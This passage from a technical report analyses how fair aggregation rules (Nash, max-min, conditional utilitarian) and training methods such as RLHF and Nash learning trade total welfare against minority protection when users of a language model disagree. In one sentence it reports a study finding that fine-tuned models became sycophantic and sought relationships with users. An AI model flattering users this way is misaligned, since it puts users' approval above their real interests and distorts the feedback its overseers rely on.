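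To turn average fair share into a floor on total welfare, take the response with the most supporters and call their number a₁. Their average utility is at least a₁/n, so their combined utility is at least a₁²/n. Set those users aside and find the most popular response among the rest, with a₂ supporters. They have at least a₂²/n. Repeating this until nobody is left gives

total welfare ≥ (a₁² + a₂² + …)/n

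The best total is a₁, so

share kept ≥ (a₁² + a₂² + …)/(a₁n)

There are at most m groups. The right-hand side is lowest when every group after the first is 1/(√m + 1) times as large as the first. Its value is then 2/(√m + 1), slightly above the bound of 2/√m − 2/m that Michorzewski and colleagues state. With 100 responses, the minimum is reached exactly when 11 users want the same response and 99 others each want a different one. The Nash rule then gives the shared response a probability of 10%, and total welfare is 2 out of a possible 11.

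| Possible responses | Largest loss, Nash rule | Limit on the loss, max-min rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17.2% | 50% |
| 4 | 33.3% | 75% |
| 10 | 51.9% | 90% |
| 100 | 81.8% | 99% |
| 10,000 | 98.0% | 99.99% |

With 100 responses, requiring only individual fair share can limit the share of total welfare kept to 20%. The Nash rule, which meets all of the requirements above, always keeps at least 18.2%. For a policy known only to be in the core, Michorzewski and colleagues prove a lower bound about half as high, 1/√m − 1/m. The worst case under the strongest requirement is therefore within a constant factor of the worst case under the weakest.

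This applies only to the worst case. In the six-against-four example, individual fair share allows a policy that gives response *a* 90% of the time, which loses 3.3% of the best total. Group fair share requires the 60/40 split, which loses 13.3%, four times as much.

In the argument above, m can be the number of rounds it takes to cover every user, so the floor doesn't depend on how many responses the model could write. If the most popular response satisfies most users, a second satisfies most of the rest, and a third satisfies everyone else, the Nash rule loses at most 26.8%, however many other responses exist. The bound on the loss becomes large only when it takes many different responses to satisfy everyone.

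### The max-min rule and very small groups

A policy that gives each of the m responses the same probability gives every user a utility of at least 1/m. The max-min rule does at least as well for the worst-off user, so each of the n users gets at least 1/m and total welfare is at least n/m. The best possible total is at most n, so the max-min rule keeps at least 1/m of it.

Actual losses can come arbitrarily close to this limit. Suppose a million users accept only response a, and nine others each accept only a response of their own. The max-min rule gives each of the ten responses a 10% probability, so it loses 90% of the best total for the sake of nine people. The Nash rule gives each of the other nine responses a probability of about one in a million and loses about 0.001%.

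Tang and colleagues instead ask how much of the highest possible minimum utility other fair rules keep. When 99 users accept only a and one accepts only b, the max-min rule gives the lone user a utility of 1/2. The Nash rule gives that user 1/100, which is 2% of the highest possible minimum. However, the max-min rule loses 49.5% of the best total, while the Nash rule loses 1%. In general, Tang and colleagues prove that the Nash rule can keep as little as about 2/n of the best minimum utility. A developer who cares mainly about the worst-off user would therefore find the Nash rule unsatisfactory.

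### Spending each share on a popular response

The conditional utilitarian rule, which Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin credit to earlier work by Duddy, gives each of the n users control of 1/n of the probability. The rule puts that share on whichever of the user's approved responses has the most supporters overall, and splits it evenly if several tie. It is a form of random dictatorship for people who accept more than one response, in which a randomly chosen user picks the acceptable response that pleases the most other people.

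Michorzewski and colleagues compare the rules on a population of four users. One approves responses a and b, one approves a and c, one approves a and d, and the last approves b, c and d. Response a has three supporters and the others have two each, so the highest possible total welfare is 3.

Under the conditional rule, the first three users put their shares on a, which gets 75%. The rule splits the fourth user's 25% equally between b, c and d. For the Nash and max-min rules, let x be the probability of a. The other responses get (1 − x)/3 each, so each of the first three users has a utility of (1 + 2x)/3 and the fourth has 1 − x. The Nash rule maximizes the product of the four utilities, which gives x = 5/8. The max-min rule makes all four utilities equal, which gives x = 2/5.

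| Rule | Probability of a | Each of b, c and d | Utility of each of the first three | Utility of the fourth | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 100% | 0% | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| Conditional utilitarian | 75% | 8.3% | 0.83 | 0.25 | 92% |
| Nash | 62.5% | 12.5% | 0.75 | 0.375 | 88% |
| Max-min | 40% | 20% | 0.6 | 0.6 | 80% |

The conditional rule never has a lower total than the Nash rule. *Funding Public Projects* (Brandl, Brandt and colleagues, 2020) proves that the Nash policy can also be divided into n equal shares, one per user, with each share going only to responses that its user accepts. In the example, the Nash policy amounts to the first user putting five-sixths of their share on a and one-sixth on b. The conditional rule puts every share where it adds the most to total welfare, so no other division of this kind can have a higher total. The conditional rule's worst-case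 floor is therefore at least as high as the Nash rule's.

Letting users spend their own shares does not by itself guarantee as much welfare as the conditional rule. If each user spreads their share equally over every response they approve, regardless of popularity, this example still keeps 79% of the maximum welfare. (Michorzewski and colleagues print 66%, but the probabilities they list give 79%.) In the worst case, though, the fraction kept falls at least as fast as 1/m^(2/3), compared with 1/√m for the conditional rule.

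According to *Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division* (2026), another advantage of the conditional rule is that users cannot gain by misreporting what they approve, as they sometimes can under the Nash and max-min rules.

But the conditional rule can leave room for a change that would help one user and hurt none. In an example from Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin, five users approve {c, d}, {d}, {a, b}, {a, c} and {b, d}. The rule gives 20% to a, 10% each to b and c, and 60% to d. Moving b's 10% to a and c's 10% to d would raise the second user's utility from 0.6 to 0.7 and leave everyone else's unchanged. No such improvement is possible under the Nash rule.

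The conditional rule's protection for groups can also be very weak. Aziz, Lederer and colleagues construct a population that, with 100 users, looks like this:

- 49 users each approve a shared response y and a personal response.
- 49 other users approve a response x and all 49 of those personal responses.
- The last two users approve only x.

Response x has 51 supporters, each personal response has 50, and y has 49. The conditional rule puts 51% on x. Each of the first 49 users then puts their 1% on their personal response, because it has one more supporter than y. This gives each of them a utility of 0.01, but they could have had 0.49 each by pooling their shares on y. The personal responses have more supporters than y only because people whom x already satisfies also support them.

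The conditional rule loses 1% of the best total here. The Nash rule gives x a probability of 51% and y 49%, and loses 1.9%. Compared with the conditional rule, it raises the utility of 49 people from 0.01 to 0.49 and lowers that of another 49 from 1 to 0.51. A developer who looked only at the price of fairness would see almost no difference between the two rules.

To avoid this problem without using the Nash rule, Aziz, Lederer and colleagues propose the maximum payment rule. It finds the response with the most supporters, gives that response all of its supporters' shares, removes those supporters, and repeats with the remaining users. In the 100-user example, it chooses the same policy as the Nash rule. In general, it guarantees any group of users who all approve a common response at least half of the average utility that average fair share requires. Unlike the Nash rule, it is also monotonic,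 which means a response never loses probability when another user approves it.

### Square roots instead of logarithms

A developer who wants a smaller loss than the Nash rule's can maximise the sum of the square roots of utilities instead of the sum of their logarithms. This is the α = 0.5 case of the family of rules that Bertsimas and colleagues study. Michorzewski and colleagues prove that it keeps at least a constant times m^(−1/3) of the best possible total welfare, compared with roughly 2m^(−1/2) for the Nash rule.

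The square-root rule loses less because it gives larger groups more than their proportional share. When users fall into separate camps, it gives each camp's response a probability proportional to the square of the camp's size. In the six-against-four example, the split is 36 to 16, so response a gets a probability of 69% and response b gets 31%. The loss falls from 13.3% to 10.3%. In the population that is worst for the Nash rule, where 11 users share a response and 99 don't, the shared response gets 55% instead of 10%, and the rule keeps 59% of the maximum total welfare instead of 18%.

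The square-root rule weakens the group guarantee. If everyone in a group S approves a common response, the rule ensures the group an average utility of at least (|S|/n)², whereas average fair share requires |S|/n. A group that makes up 40% of users is therefore guaranteed only 0.16 instead of 0.40, and one that makes up 10% only 0.01 instead of 0.10, so smaller groups lose a larger share of their guarantee. Individuals can also fall below their fair share. In the four-person example, the square-root rule keeps 93% of the best total, slightly more than the conditional rule, but the fourth user's utility is 0.21, below the 0.25 that individual fair share requires.

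More generally, a rule that maximises the sum of u^α, with α between 0 and 1, keeps at least a constant times m^(1/(2−α) − 1) of the maximum total welfare and guarantees groups an average utility of (|S|/n)^(1/(1−α)). Here α = 1 gives the utilitarian rule and values near 0 give rules close to Nash, the reverse of the previous section. Among rules that maximise a sum of transformed utilities, only the Nash rule satisfies group fair share, so any move from it towards the utilitarian rule gives up some proportional protection.

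### Losses in simulated populations

To see what happens away from the worst case, Michorzewski and colleagues generated random populations with between 10 and 1,000 voters and between 2 and 100 options. They drew 500 populations for each combination of sizes and used three ways of generating approvals:

- Random points: voters and options are points in a square, and each voter approves the nearest ones.
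- Independent approvals: each voter approves each option by chance, with no connection between voters or options.
- Noisy rankings: each voter starts from one of three reference rankings, changes it at random, and approves the top part.

In all three, the number of options a voter tends to approve is random and averages about half of them. The table gives the average share of the best total kept with 1,000 voters, with the lowest of the 500 results in brackets.

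| Approvals | Options | Conditional utilitarian | Nash | Max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random points | 10 | 92% (73%) | 86% (67%) | 72% (49%) |
| Random points | 50 | 93% (70%) | 85% (66%) | 72% (57%) |
| Independent approvals | 10 | 99% (96%) | 97% (91%) | 97% (90%) |
| Independent approvals | 50 | 99% (98%) | 96% (93%) | 95% (92%) |
| Noisy rankings | 10 | 97% (94%) | 91% (86%) | 82% (57%) |
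| Noisy rankings | 50 | 98% (95%) | 92% (86%) | 78% (54%) |

The conditional rule loses 1% to 8% on average, the Nash rule 3% to 15%, and the max-min rule 3% to 28%. (According to the paper's text, the conditional rule keeps at least 96% in all three models, but the paper's table shows 92% to 93% for random points.) These losses are all far below the theoretical limits. With 50 options, the Nash rule could in principle lose 75%, but its largest loss in any population in the table was 34%.

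The small losses with independent approvals are weak evidence that a rule works well, because almost any policy comes close to the best total in that model. When 1,000 voters each approve about half the options at random, every option has roughly the same number of supporters. Even the uncoordinated method keeps 95% to 97% of the best total. The other two models are better tests of a fair rule because they have groups of voters with similar tastes, and losses there are several times larger. Across the three models, the max-min rule's average loss with ten options ranges from 3% to 28%, although Michorzewski and colleagues describe the differences between the models as small.

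Voters who accept about half of the options are also easy to please. The worst cases depend on people who accept only one response, and none of the three models produces many of them. Whether these simulations are a good guide for a language model depends on how many of its users accept only one response and how similar their demands are.

Fain and colleagues instead looked at real votes from seven elections in which 200 to 3,000 residents chose public projects for a city to fund. In almost all of them, a core allocation and the allocation with the highest total welfare funded the same projects after rounding. In Boston, where more than 2,000 people voted on ten projects, the two lists were identical. Fain and colleagues suggest that this may be because voters' preferences were roughly independent, and no large minority wanted entirely different things from the majority.

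In those elections, each project had a fixed cost, which reduced the welfare lost to fairness. Once the most popular project was paid for, the rest of the money had to go elsewhere, so even the utilitarian allocation served a range of people. By contrast, a language model can give the most popular response every time, so sharing probability with a minority always takes some away from that response.

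## When a fair policy costs little or nothing

Dividing probability between rival responses is only one way to handle disagreement. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, describe three forms of pluralism in a language model:

- Distributional pluralism: the model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would.
- Overton pluralism: the model presents all the reasonable answers to a question, usually in one response. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of views that the public considers acceptable.
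- Steerable pluralism: the model answers from a particular perspective when someone specifies it.

These forms have very different effects on total welfare, and a population of two groups is enough to show why.

### Two groups with nothing in common

Suppose a share p of users, at least half, value response a at 1, and the rest value response b at 1. Neither group gets anything from the other's response. (The two-group formulas in this section come from direct calculation, not from a published paper.)

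The utilitarian rule always gives a, so the average utility is p. The Nash rule gives a with probability p. Members of the majority then have a utility of p and members of the minority have 1 − p, so the average is p² + (1 − p)², and

Nash loss = 1 − (p² + (1 − p)²)/p

The loss is zero at an even split, because every division of the probability then gives the same total welfare. It peaks at 17.2%, the limit already given for two possible responses, when p is about 0.71. It then falls towards zero as the minority shrinks and the Nash rule gives it less probability.

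The max-min rule gives each response half the time, so every user has a utility of 1/2 and

Max-min loss = 1 − 1/(2p)

This loss keeps growing as the minority shrinks, and approaches 50%.

The Nash peak of 17.2% is higher than the 6.7% limit for two people because each group contains many people. In a population of 100, a group of 70 appears in the Nash product 70 times and a group of 30 appears 30 times, whereas two individuals appear once each. Two individuals whose wishes conflict completely lose no total welfare, but three users who divide two to one lose 16.7%.

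In this population, a distributionally pluralistic model follows the same policy as the Nash rule, so it has the same loss. Sorensen and colleagues see distributional pluralism as crucial for simulating a population, for example to pilot a survey, where the model should reproduce people's answers in the right proportions. Someone who asks a chatbot for help, however, wants an answer that suits them. Sorensen and colleagues also point out that such a model often repeats harmful opinions if they are common, and that a general-purpose model has no obvious population to match.

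Ordinary alignment training already moves models away from this pattern. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* re-examined earlier findings that alignment makes a model's responses less diverse. According to that analysis, aligned models give longer responses, each covering what the original model would have spread over several samples.

### A response that both groups accept

If we add a compromise response worth c to everyone, where c is at least 1/2, the max-min rule can always choose it, because no other policy guarantees everyone more.

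For the Nash rule, consider moving a little probability from the compromise to a. For each unit of probability moved, the majority's utility rises by a fraction (1 − c)/c and the minority's falls by a fraction 1. Weighting these changes by the size of the groups gives

p(1 − c)/c − (1 − p) = (p − c)/c

If c is at least p, this is not positive, so the Nash rule selects the compromise. The compromise also has the highest total welfare, so all three rules select it and the loss is zero.

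If c is below p, the utilitarian rule goes back to always giving a. The Nash rule gives a with probability (p − c)/(1 − c) and the compromise the rest of the time, which leads to

average utility under the Nash rule = p² + (1 − p)² × c/(1 − c)

With p = 0.7 and c = 0.6, the Nash rule gives the compromise 75% of the time, option a 25% of the time, and option b never. Compared with having no compromise available, the majority's utility stays at 0.7 and the minority's rises from 0.3 to 0.45. The Nash rule loses 10.7% of total welfare. The max-min rule always gives the compromise and loses 14.3%.

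| Majority share | Nash, no compromise | Max-min, no compromise | Nash, c = 0.6 | Max-min, c = 0.6 | Nash, c = 0.8 | Max-min, c = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 13.3% | 16.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 70% | 17.1% | 28.6% | 10.7% | 14.3% | 0% | 0% |
| 80% | 15.0% | 37.5% | 12.5% | 25.0% | 0% | 0% |
| 90% | 8.9% | 44.4% | 8.3% | 33.3% | 5.6% | 11.1% |

A mediocre compromise is enough to avoid a loss of total welfare when the groups are close in size. With a 90% majority, even a good compromise leaves some loss, though it makes the loss under the max-min rule much smaller.

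### Whether models can write good compromises

An Overton-pluralistic response could be a natural compromise, but people may not value an answer that gives space to views they reject. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, using 20 divisive issues in US politics. They asked each of 7,434 Americans for their position on four issues and had them rate one AI answer on each. Some answers argued for one side. Others were balanced, with a short paragraph from each side and a closing sentence on the tradeoffs. The table gives average approval, from 0 for strong disapproval to 1 for strong approval.

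| Answer | Approval, conservative side | Approval, liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Liberal | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Rescaling these scores so that each side's approval is 1 for its own answer and 0 for the opposing answer makes them comparable with the two-group model. The balanced answer then scores about 0.78 with both sides. By the formulas above, a fair rule would not reduce total welfare on an average issue unless one side made up more than 78% of users.

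The size of any remaining loss depends heavily on whether the approval scores are rescaled. If 90% of users were on the conservative side, always giving the balanced answer would lose 13.6% of the best total on the rescaled values, but 4.6% on the raw scores. The raw loss is smaller because users' raw scores are substantial even for an answer that argues against them.

Balanced answers also did worse on some issues than on average. On abortion, conservatives' approval fell by 26% when the answer was balanced instead of conservative, and on cutting police funding, liberals' approval fell by 14%. Stray and colleagues attribute these drops to people who object to any mention of the other side. One participant wrote of a balanced answer, "There is no place for school vouchers, period." For people like this, c is close to zero, and a compromise cannot reduce the loss.

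Models do not always write such balanced answers unless asked. In the same study, average approval on the conservative side was between 0.59 and 0.64 for the default answers of all five models tested, compared with 0.68 for the balanced answer. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) found a larger shortfall in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, which considered more than two sides. They asked 1,209 Americans to write their views and rate how well answers from eight models represented those views. They then grouped participants by their agreement with each other's statements, and counted a viewpoint as covered if its holders felt mostly represented on average.

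The models covered 35% to 41% of viewpoints. The best answers from all eight models together covered only 69%. Weighting viewpoints by the number of people who hold them, which is closer to total welfare, raises the average for a single model to 48%. Those models are now old, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues did not instruct them to be balanced. But their results show that an answer that presents two sides can leave out many people. On gun control, they found six distinct viewpoints, including one that 61% of participants held.

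Training can help with this. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to train one small model to cover several perspectives on its own. An earlier system needed a set of models for different communities and another to summarise their answers.

A model also needs information about the people it is writing for. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) tested compromise statements on simulated voters with detailed personal profiles. Under the paper's criterion, a group with 30% of the voters can block a statement if all its members prefer more than 70% of the alternatives to that statement. A statement's score is the smallest extra margin that prevents every group from blocking it, so zero is best.

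On abortion, with a mixed population of voters, GPT scored 0.003 when given descriptions of a sample of them and 0.010 when given only the topic. A randomly chosen statement scored 0.061. When all the voters were conservative, GPT's scores rose to 0.107 with the descriptions and 0.278 without them, while a random statement scored 0.175. A voting procedure that chose among existing statements scored about 0.001 with both populations. Chooi and colleagues had expected this weakness in GPT, since developers train models to suit the general population. Their voters were language models, so the size of the effect among real people is uncertain.

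### Letting each group win where it cares most

The loss also depends on whether a fair rule is applied to each prompt separately or to everything a user asks. Suppose two equal groups, A and B, disagree on two topics. On the first, members of A value their answer at 9 and members of B value theirs at 1. On the second, the values are reversed. Total welfare is highest when the model gives A's answer on the first topic and B's on the second, and every user then gets 9.

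If a developer applies the Nash rule to each topic separately, the difference in stakes again has no effect. The rule splits the probability evenly on both topics, so each user gets 4.5 from one and 0.5 from the other. The total falls by 44%.

The max-min rule does even worse if it compares raw utilities topic by topic. It gives the group with more at stake its answer only 10% of the time, so both groups get 0.9 on each topic. Every user ends up with 1.8 in total, a loss of 80%.

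Both losses disappear if the developer first adds up each user's utility over the two topics. One member of A and one member of B can have a combined utility of at most 18. The product of utilities and the lowest utility are both highest when each has 9, so the Nash and max-min rules choose the same policy as the utilitarian rule.

Random dictatorship does not benefit in the same way. If one randomly chosen user decides both topics, that user's group gets 10 and the other group gets nothing, so the average is still 5.

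Pooling works only if the groups care most about different things. If 70% of users disagree with the other 30% on both topics, and everyone cares equally about both, the Nash rule still loses 17.1% of total welfare. The developer also has to know how much each topic matters to each group, which ordinary comparisons do not record.

An occasional user in B who asks only about the first topic never gets a suitable answer, however well B does on the second. This loss does not show up if the developer calculates utilities for whole groups. Calculating them for each user would reveal it, but would also bring back part of the conflict.

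### Giving different users different answers

If the model can distinguish the two groups, it can give a to the majority and b to the minority. Everyone then has a utility of 1, which maximizes the sum, the product and the minimum of utilities. With a 70% majority, the total is 43% higher than under the best policy that treats all users alike. This requires steerable pluralism and a way to determine which perspective a user wants.

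In practice the model often has to guess which group a user belongs to. Suppose it guesses correctly with probability q, whichever group that is, and answers accordingly. Every user then has an expected utility of q, so guessing is equivalent to a compromise response worth q, and the earlier formulas apply with q in place of c. If q is at least p, a fair rule loses no total welfare compared with the best policy available to a model with that information. If the majority is 70% and the guess is right only 60% of the time, always giving response a produces a higher total than following the guess, and the Nash rule loses 10.7% of that higher total.

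In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) estimated how much a model could gain from knowing its users. They inferred people's tastes from about 128,000 votes on Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. They then simulated choosing among ten models' answers to the same prompt.

Choosing a model based on the prompt alone won 54% of predicted comparisons against always using the single best model, where 50% would mean no improvement. Choosing based on both the prompt and the user's tastes won 65%, and describing those tastes in the best model's instructions worked about as well. When the simulation had to learn the tastes from 40 choices between pairs of answers, it achieved 58% of the extra gain from knowing them exactly.

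These figures come from a statistical model of users, and tests with real people have been less encouraging. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, brought back 530 participants from the PRISM dataset two years after they had rated AI answers. Each participant talked to four versions of a small Llama model without knowing which was which:

- the standard model;
- the model with a written description of the participant in its instructions;
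- a model fine-tuned on all participants' ratings together;
- a model fine-tuned to adapt to each participant's own ratings.

Participants preferred both fine-tuned models to the other two, but adapting to the individual was only marginally better than pooling everyone's ratings. Kirk and colleagues note that a model trained on pooled ratings can learn what people who ask certain kinds of question tend to like. The ratings were also two years old, so they may have been a poor guide to what each person wanted.

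*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) reports similarly disappointing results. People judged 54.6% of personalised responses to be no better than generic ones, and some open models' responses got worse with personalisation. Language models used as judges gave higher ratings than people did, so automated tests can exaggerate the benefit.

Personalisation also helps some users more than others. In *UXBench Pro* (2026), a test of personalised conversations, expressive users preferred responses based on their profile 62.8% of the time, but silent users only 39.5%. A developer who personalises every answer could therefore make silent users worse off, even if average welfare rises. In the same test, the benefit of personalisation shrank once the conversation had revealed what the user wanted.

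A model can also change its answers in response to a user's profile without giving the user what they want. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) illustrates this with two groups of equal size, where 80% of people in the first group and 20% in the second choose answer A. A model that reverses the groups gives A 20% of the time to the first and 80% of the time to the second. If each person values only the answer they would choose, the average utility is 0.32, compared with 0.5 if the model ignored the groups and tossed a coin. A developer who checked only the overall frequencies would miss this failure, because the model still gives A half the time, which matches the whole population.

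### When personal answers cannot remove the conflict

Some outputs have to be the same for everyone. Chooi and colleagues discuss the Habermas machine, which drafts statements of common ground for a group to vote on. A citizens' assembly that wants one joint statement cannot give each member a different version, so it can avoid ignoring the minority only by compromising or dividing influence.

Other answers affect people besides the person who asked. Stray and colleagues argue that one AI source that both sides trust is better than conflicting sources that are each trusted by one side. On the rescaled values from their survey, replacing balanced answers with partisan ones would raise everyone's utility from 0.78 to 1. But if living among people who get partisan answers lowered everyone's utility by more than 0.22, total welfare would fall.

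There is little evidence on the size of that cost. *Tailored to you* (2026), a five-day Google DeepMind study of 992 people, found that personalised models changed how participants sought advice and shared information. It also notes that effects outside the conversation, such as on personal relationships, are still largely unstudied.

A user's immediate approval may also be a poor measure of how much a personalised answer benefits them. In the *PRISM-X* experiment, fine-tuning made models more sycophantic and more inclined to seek a relationship with the user, and participants rewarded both traits. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* found that models covered fewer viewpoints once a user revealed their belief. Personalisation can therefore undermine Overton pluralism, and users who want to hear opposing views may not see them.

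Finally, the model may know nothing about the user. Demographic information is a weak substitute for knowing someone's preferences. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the US and Germany to rate AI responses to prompts about gender. Agreement about toxicity among people of the same gender, ethnicity or political leaning ranged from 0.33 to 0.44, on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

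For new users, the personalised model that Kirk and colleagues trained uses a generic profile of what its training users had in common. New users therefore all get the same policy, and the developer again has to decide how much weight that policy gives to a minority.

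## What comparison data can reveal about welfare

The losses calculated so far all assume that the developer knows everyone's utilities. In practice, a developer usually has only comparisons, which show which option an annotator prefers but not by how much. An annotator who picks a over b may find b useless or may barely notice a difference. The best achievable total welfare, against which every loss is measured, is therefore uncertain too.

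### Different populations, identical data

Annotators' inconsistency carries some information about strength, because people rarely pick the worse of two responses when the difference matters a lot to them. For a single user with utilities u between 0 and 1, the Bradley–Terry formula becomes

probability that the user prefers y to z = 1 / (1 + e^(−η(u(y) − u(z))))

The setting η measures how reliably users pick what they like better. At η = 4.6, a user picks a worthless response over a perfect one 1% of the time. If the responses differ by only 0.05, the user picks the worse one 44% of the time. (Some papers write β for this setting, but here β already stands for how strongly RLHF favours high scores.)

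Suppose many users each compare a with b once, and each response wins half the time. At η = 4.6, at least three populations fit these data:

- Everyone is indifferent.
- Half the users value only a, at 1, and the other half value only b, at 1.
- 10.5% of users value only a, at 1, and the other 89.5% value only b, at 0.05.

In the last population, the average utility is 0.105 if the model always gives a and 0.045 if it always gives b. A developer who chose b would lose 57% of the best total and could not detect the loss from the data. Halpern and colleagues explain that this ambiguity arises whenever choice probabilities are not a linear function of the utility gap. The Bradley–Terry curve flattens for large gaps, so a very strong preference adds little more to the win rate than a fairly strong one.

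Applying a fair rule requires distinguishing an indifferent population from an evenly split one, because only the split one has groups to protect. One comparison per annotator cannot distinguish them. According to Halpern and colleagues, two can be enough to recover the population's mix of preferences if those preferences have a suitable structure. Asking annotators to pick the best of three responses can also work. The time annotators take to answer also gives information about how strong their preferences are.

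With many comparisons from one person, a developer could estimate that person's utilities up to an added constant. But comparing utilities across people would still require assuming that everyone has the same η. Under that assumption, a careful annotator who always notices and prefers the slightly shorter answer would seem to care intensely about length, while a hurried annotator with a lot at stake would seem nearly indifferent.

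### RLHF and the Borda rule

Halpern and colleagues show that when annotators disagree, fitting one reward model combines their preferences by the Borda rule, a voting method. A response's Borda score is the probability that a random annotator prefers it to a random response from the comparison pool.

Fitting adjusts each response's reward until its predicted average win rate equals its observed one, which is its Borda score. Otherwise, a small change to that reward would improve the fit. The predicted average is the same increasing function of the reward for every response, so a response with a higher Borda score must have a higher reward.

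RLHF therefore favours the response with the highest Borda score, and without a penalty it gives that response all the probability. If the developer first replaces split votes with the majority's label, RLHF instead ranks responses by the Copeland rule, which counts the head-to-head majority votes each response wins.

A Borda score depends on which other responses are in the pool. Suppose six users rank a first, b second and c third, while four rank b first, c second and a third. Suppose also that annotators always choose according to their rankings and that every pair is equally common.

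| Response | Wins against a | Wins against b | Wins against c | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| b | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| c | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

RLHF chooses b, although six of the ten prefer a. It would choose a if c were not in the pool. Choosing b could be an improvement if the six like b almost as much as a. But the comparisons would be the same if the six found b nearly worthless and c slightly worse, and then choosing b would lower the total from 6 to about 4.

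Near-copies of a response have a similar effect, because each copy counts as another opponent. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to responses with many close neighbours in the pool. To use it, a developer has to decide which responses count as close.

The Borda result also assumes that the reward model can give every response any score, but real reward models score responses through shared parameters. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies rewards that are linear in a fixed set of features, and proves that training can then rank response b above response a even when every annotator prefers a. The same few weights have to fit all comparisons, so training may rank a unanimous pair wrongly to fit other pairs better. Total welfare can then fall even though the annotators agree about the two responses.

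### Nash learning and maximal lotteries

Nash learning from human feedback trains towards the equilibrium of a game between two policies, rather than using a single reward. Each policy scores when annotators prefer its response to the other's. Halpern and colleagues note that, with a fixed set of responses and no penalty, the equilibrium policy is a maximal lottery, voting theorists' term for a probability distribution over responses that no other distribution beats on average.

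If one response wins a majority against every other, as a does in the table above, the maximal lottery always gives that response. Despite the shared name, Nash learning therefore does not protect a minority the way the Nash rule does.

Nash learning mixes responses when majorities form a cycle. Suppose 45% of users rank three responses a, b, c, 30% rank them b, c, a, and 25% rank them c, a, b. Then a beats b with 70% of the votes, b beats c with 75%, and c beats a with 55%. The maximal lottery gives a 50%, b 10% and c 40%, while random dictatorship would give them 45%, 30% and 25%. Response b has more first choices than c but gets a quarter of c's probability, because it loses heavily to a. The mixing comes from the cycle and doesn't tend to match the groups' shares of the population.

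### How much welfare the missing information can cost

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how badly a method can do when it uses only comparisons. A method's distortion is the highest possible ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves. A method with a distortion of 2 can lose up to half of the best achievable average utility, and in general the largest fraction lost is 1 − 1/distortion. The paper assumes that users choose by the Bradley–Terry formula above, with utilities between 0 and 1, and that the number of comparisons is unlimited, so none of the loss comes from having too little data.

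Their lower bound extends the third population from earlier. Instead of one response b, suppose there are a great many, each worth 0.05 to the 89.5% of users who don't want a. Every response still wins half of its comparisons against every other. A method that sees one comparison per user can't tell which response is a, so it can do no better than guess, and with so many responses it almost never finds a. As the majority's utility approaches zero and the size of the minority adjusts to keep every contest even, the distortion approaches

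D = (η/2) × (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η))

For large η, this is about η/2. Nash learning never does worse than D. Its policy is an equilibrium, so it wins at least half of its comparisons against any other policy, including the one with the highest total welfare. The Bradley–Terry curve is steepest when two utilities are equal, and its average slope over the whole range is smaller by a factor of D. A policy can therefore win half the comparisons with a lower average utility, but lower by at most a factor of D.

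RLHF without the penalty has a distortion of at most D². For large η, its distortion is at least about η, twice that of Nash learning. The same results apply to direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

| η | How often a user picks a worthless response over a perfect one | Largest loss, Nash learning | Limit on the loss, RLHF without the penalty |
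|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 7.6% | 14.6% |
| 2 | 12% | 23.8% | 42.0% |
| 4.6 | 1% | 57.3% | 81.8% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 80.0% | 96.0% |

Gölz and colleagues call the distortion of 2.34 at η = 4.6 a quite reasonable worst-case guarantee. It is far better than the guarantees from earlier voting theory, which assumes that users never make mistakes and in which distortion grows with the number of options. But it still allows a 57% loss of welfare, even with no fairness requirement.

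The limits get worse as users become more reliable, because reliable choices show less about how strongly users prefer one response to another. In the compromise example from the start of the report, c is worth 0.8 to everyone. When η is below about 8, the six users who want a often pick c over it by mistake, while the four who want b almost never pick a over c. Response c then wins most comparisons, and both methods choose it, which gives the highest total welfare, 8. When η is above about 10, the six users choose a reliably enough for it to win, and both methods choose it, for a total of 6.

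At η = 9, the methods choose different responses. Nash learning chooses a, which beats c in 51.5% of comparisons. If every pair is compared equally often, RLHF chooses c, which has a higher Borda score than a because it beats b more often than a does. Nash learning has the better worst case, but here it loses 25% of the best total welfare, while RLHF loses none.

### When the penalty makes RLHF much worse

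The limits for RLHF in the table assume that it can move the policy as far as it likes. Gölz and colleagues prove that RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with η once the policy has to stay close to the starting model. Their construction looks like this at η = 10:

- One user in 2,000 values only b, at 1.
- All the others value c at 1, a at 0.1 and b at 0.
- Response c appears in the comparison pool 3,000 times as often as a or b.
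- The starting model splits its answers between a and b and almost never writes c.

Both a and b nearly always lose to c, but b wins 0.055% of the time, because of the tiny minority, and a wins only 0.037% of the time. Almost all comparisons that involve a or b are against c, so the reward model scores b above a. This would not matter if the trained model could give c, but it can't, because its distance from the starting model is limited. RLHF therefore moves nearly all the probability to b, which has an average utility of 0.0005, 99.5% less than the 0.1 that a would have given.

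Users prefer a in 73% of direct comparisons with b, and Nash learning uses that result. Its distortion, measured against the best policy within the allowed distance of the starting model, stays at D for any starting model and any allowed distance. If the developer also correlates the responses in each pair instead of drawing them independently, RLHF's distortion has no upper limit.

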